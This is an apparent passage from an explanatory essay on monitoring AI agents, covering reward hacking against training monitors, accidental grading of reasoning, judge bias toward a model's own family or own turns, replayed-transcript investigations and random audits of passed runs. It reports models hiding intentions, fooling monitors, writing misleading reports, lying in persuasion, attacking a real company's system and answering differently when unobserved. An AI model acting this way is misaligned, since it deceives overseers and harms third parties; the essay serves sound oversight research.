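Developers may also use a monitor to penalise cheating during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a small model adapted to such monitors and usually kept cheating. The study compared these real monitors with simulated ones that had access to the truth but gave some wrong verdicts at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

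The likely reason is that a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. A real monitor tends to make the same mistake about the same kind of text, so a model that starts writing such text will keep benefiting. A monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will perform against a model trained on its verdicts, because its performance also depends on the pattern of its mistakes.

All of this evidence concerns judges whose scores affect training. A developer can avoid much of the pressure by keeping a monitor's scores out of training. OpenAI adopted such a policy for written reasoning after finding in 2025 that strong supervision of reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

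Keeping to such a policy has proved difficult. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed in May 2026 that the company had unintentionally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in what monitors could learn from the reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that an error affecting three models had exposed about 8% of reasoning texts to the reward function.

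These policies also protect only the reasoning. Graders normally read an agent's final answer or report, because that is what the user receives. The final report is therefore probably more adapted to judges than any other part of the transcript, and it is also the part busy people are most likely to read.

### Adapting without a motive

One could reasonably object to comparing agents with applicants, because applicants have a financial stake in the verdict and agents don't. The freelance designer in the tax example wants to save $400, and a veteran needs the monthly payment. If an agent gains nothing from a favourable verdict, it may have no reason to tailor its account.

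An agent can learn to write "All tests pass" because graders score such reports higher, without wanting a favourable verdict. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the general principle that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever pattern inside a model led to the rewarded behaviour. That pattern could be a desire for reward or a simple habit.

Kenton and colleagues, for example, told one version of their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to important mistakes, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Training also taught the model that solved the problems to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, because correct answers earned more reward.

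Rewarding persuasion can similarly make models less honest. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models rewarded only for changing people's beliefs used many more dishonest tactics, because the reward treated honest and dishonest tactics alike. Some of their fabrications were deceptive, while others came from language models' ordinary tendency to invent facts. Better guidance and a reward that also counted honesty made the models more honest and more persuasive, so developers may not always have to choose between the two.

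Motives still matter for predicting how an agent will behave with a new judge. An agent that writes "All tests pass" out of habit will write it no matter who reads the report, but one that works out what its judge wants could change its account as soon as the judge changes, like an applicant who has read the manual.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this second tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents about programming in which graders rewarded a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and subtracted the second copy's use of the style from the first's.

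The difference is 100 percentage points if both copies always follow the grader, −100 if both always follow the user, and 0 if neither the grader nor the user affects either copy. Using two copies matters because a single copy might adopt a style just from reading about it so often.

The researchers applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Later versions generally had a stronger tendency to side with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. In a separate test, the model had to break a promise to complete a task. Whether its documents said that graders rewarded honesty affected the later version's honesty far more than the early version's.

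This was a single training run, and safety training might have changed the result. Reward also reinforces only the behavior a model tries, so many models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more. Reward makes persuasive but inaccurate reports more likely, but a developer still has to look at a model's reports to find out how many are inaccurate.

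### Judges from the agent's own family

A human judge who is related to a party normally steps aside, but developers often use one of their own models to monitor another. The monitor could favour text that resembles its own.

A judge's bias toward its own model family is hard to measure because that family's answers may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. In head-to-head comparisons, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, and judges from the three other families gave them 54.4%. The bias is the difference of 7.6 percentage points.

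The researchers found such a difference in all four families they tested, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. No judge was rating its own answers. Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to it, and controlling for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability caused the effect.

Other tests have had mixed results. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own model families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for the effect in three families and didn't find it.

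Hiding the author's name may do little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. The rest must come from the text itself or from the judge sharing the author's views about medicine.

The family effect is real in some cases but usually modest, and these tests used answers to questions, not long agent transcripts. A developer could measure the effect for a particular monitor by having models from several families judge the same runs, including some whose correct verdicts are already known. If the developer's monitor passes more of the bad runs than equally capable models from other families do, it needs to be paired with a monitor from another family.

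A larger problem can arise when a model checks work in the same conversation in which it did the work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes and the forwarding of confidential email. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user submitted it in a new conversation. In one test, this made approval of insecure code written after a prompt injection five times as likely.

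The model's ratings of its own code also became less informative. When the researchers showed it the code in a new conversation, a working change outscored a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated the code in the same reply where it wrote it. Telling a model that it had written something didn't cause the effect by itself, so the layout of the conversation mattered more than the stated author.

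The bias was strongest for actions the model had just taken. A developer who tests a self-checking model on a fixed set of mistakes made by others could therefore conclude that it works well, then get worse results in use. Running the check in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

### Checks that no tax office can run

The IRS can't repeat the designer's hospital stay with a different accountant to see whether her return would still be late. An AI developer can often run this kind of test on an agent, and Anthropic's investigation shows how useful it is.

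The company had kept its transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 of them and missed a group that also had internet access. It later searched roughly 481 million, using a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Few public agencies could reread years of cases so quickly after learning of a new problem.

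The agent must not have access to the system that stores such logs. It also matters who reads them, and in this search a Claude model judged other Claude models. Anthropic has given METR, an outside evaluator, access to run its own investigation.

Anthropic also restarted runs from chosen points after editing the evidence. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In repeats of the unedited run, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. Adding a banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a clear message from the operator cut it to zero. The model had mostly relied on an assumption that it had permission, which it almost never questioned in its written reasoning.

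The developer can also ask several copies of an agent the same question under different conditions. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tools' replies from the original run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly said so in response to only 1%. The evidence was recognisable, but the model's earlier decisions seem to have affected how it interpreted the replies.

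In another comparison, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question said that the answer was a private note its operators wouldn't read. A tax office would learn a lot from seeing what applicants write when they think no official will read it.

These methods have limits. An edited transcript doesn't perfectly recreate the original situation, and Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results. Some work can't be repeated, so a judge that inspects what the agent left behind may be the best alternative. Copies of a model can also share a mistake. If every copy misunderstands how payments work, a hundred of them can agree that customers won't be charged twice.

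### Checking a random sample of passed runs

A developer can't investigate every run this thoroughly, so it helps to know what a limited number of checks can achieve. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 90 of the bad runs and raises 198 false alarms, or 2% of the 9,900 good runs. Then the agent's accounts become more persuasive, perhaps after another round of training, and the monitor catches only 60. (These numbers are invented.)

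| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Good runs flagged | 198 | 198 |
| All runs flagged | 288 | 258 |
| Runs passed | 9,712 | 9,742 |
| Bad runs among those passed | 10 (0.10%) | 40 (0.41%) |

The share of bad runs among those passed has risen fourfold, but the developer sees only that the monitor now raises 30 fewer flags, which could easily look like an improvement in the agent.

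Suppose the developer picks 5% of the passed runs at random, or 487, and has someone check each one against independent evidence. On average, this will find 2 of the 40 bad runs. If each check takes half an hour, the work will take about 240 hours. Catching 36 of the 40 would require checking 90% of the passed runs, or nearly 8,800.

The same checks are much more useful as a measurement. Two bad runs among 487 is a rate of 0.41%, which implies about 40 among all 9,742. A single sample gives only a rough estimate. If there are 40 bad runs, the sample has about a 13% chance of containing none, and finding two is compatible with anything from about 5 to 145 missed runs.

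After ten batches of this size, the developer would expect to have found about 20 bad runs that the monitor missed if it catches 60% of bad runs, but only about 5 if it catches 90%. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. At 60%, the checks would still have caught only about 20 of the 400 bad runs that the monitor missed, but the developer would know that the monitor had got worse and could try to repair it.

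The sample has to be random for this to work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises OpenAI for reporting that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious misconduct, a perfect score on those cases is weak evidence about the rest. In the example, employees might notice 20 obvious bad runs. The monitor could flag all 20 but only half of the other 80, catching 60 of the 100. Extra checks on the most dangerous runs are still worthwhile, but they would not measure the error rate for ordinary runs.

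The person or model doing the checks also has to look beyond the agent's account. If persuasive reports cause the checker to miss half of the bad runs in the sample, the checker will find one bad run on average, and the developer will estimate that the monitor missed 20 when it actually missed 40.
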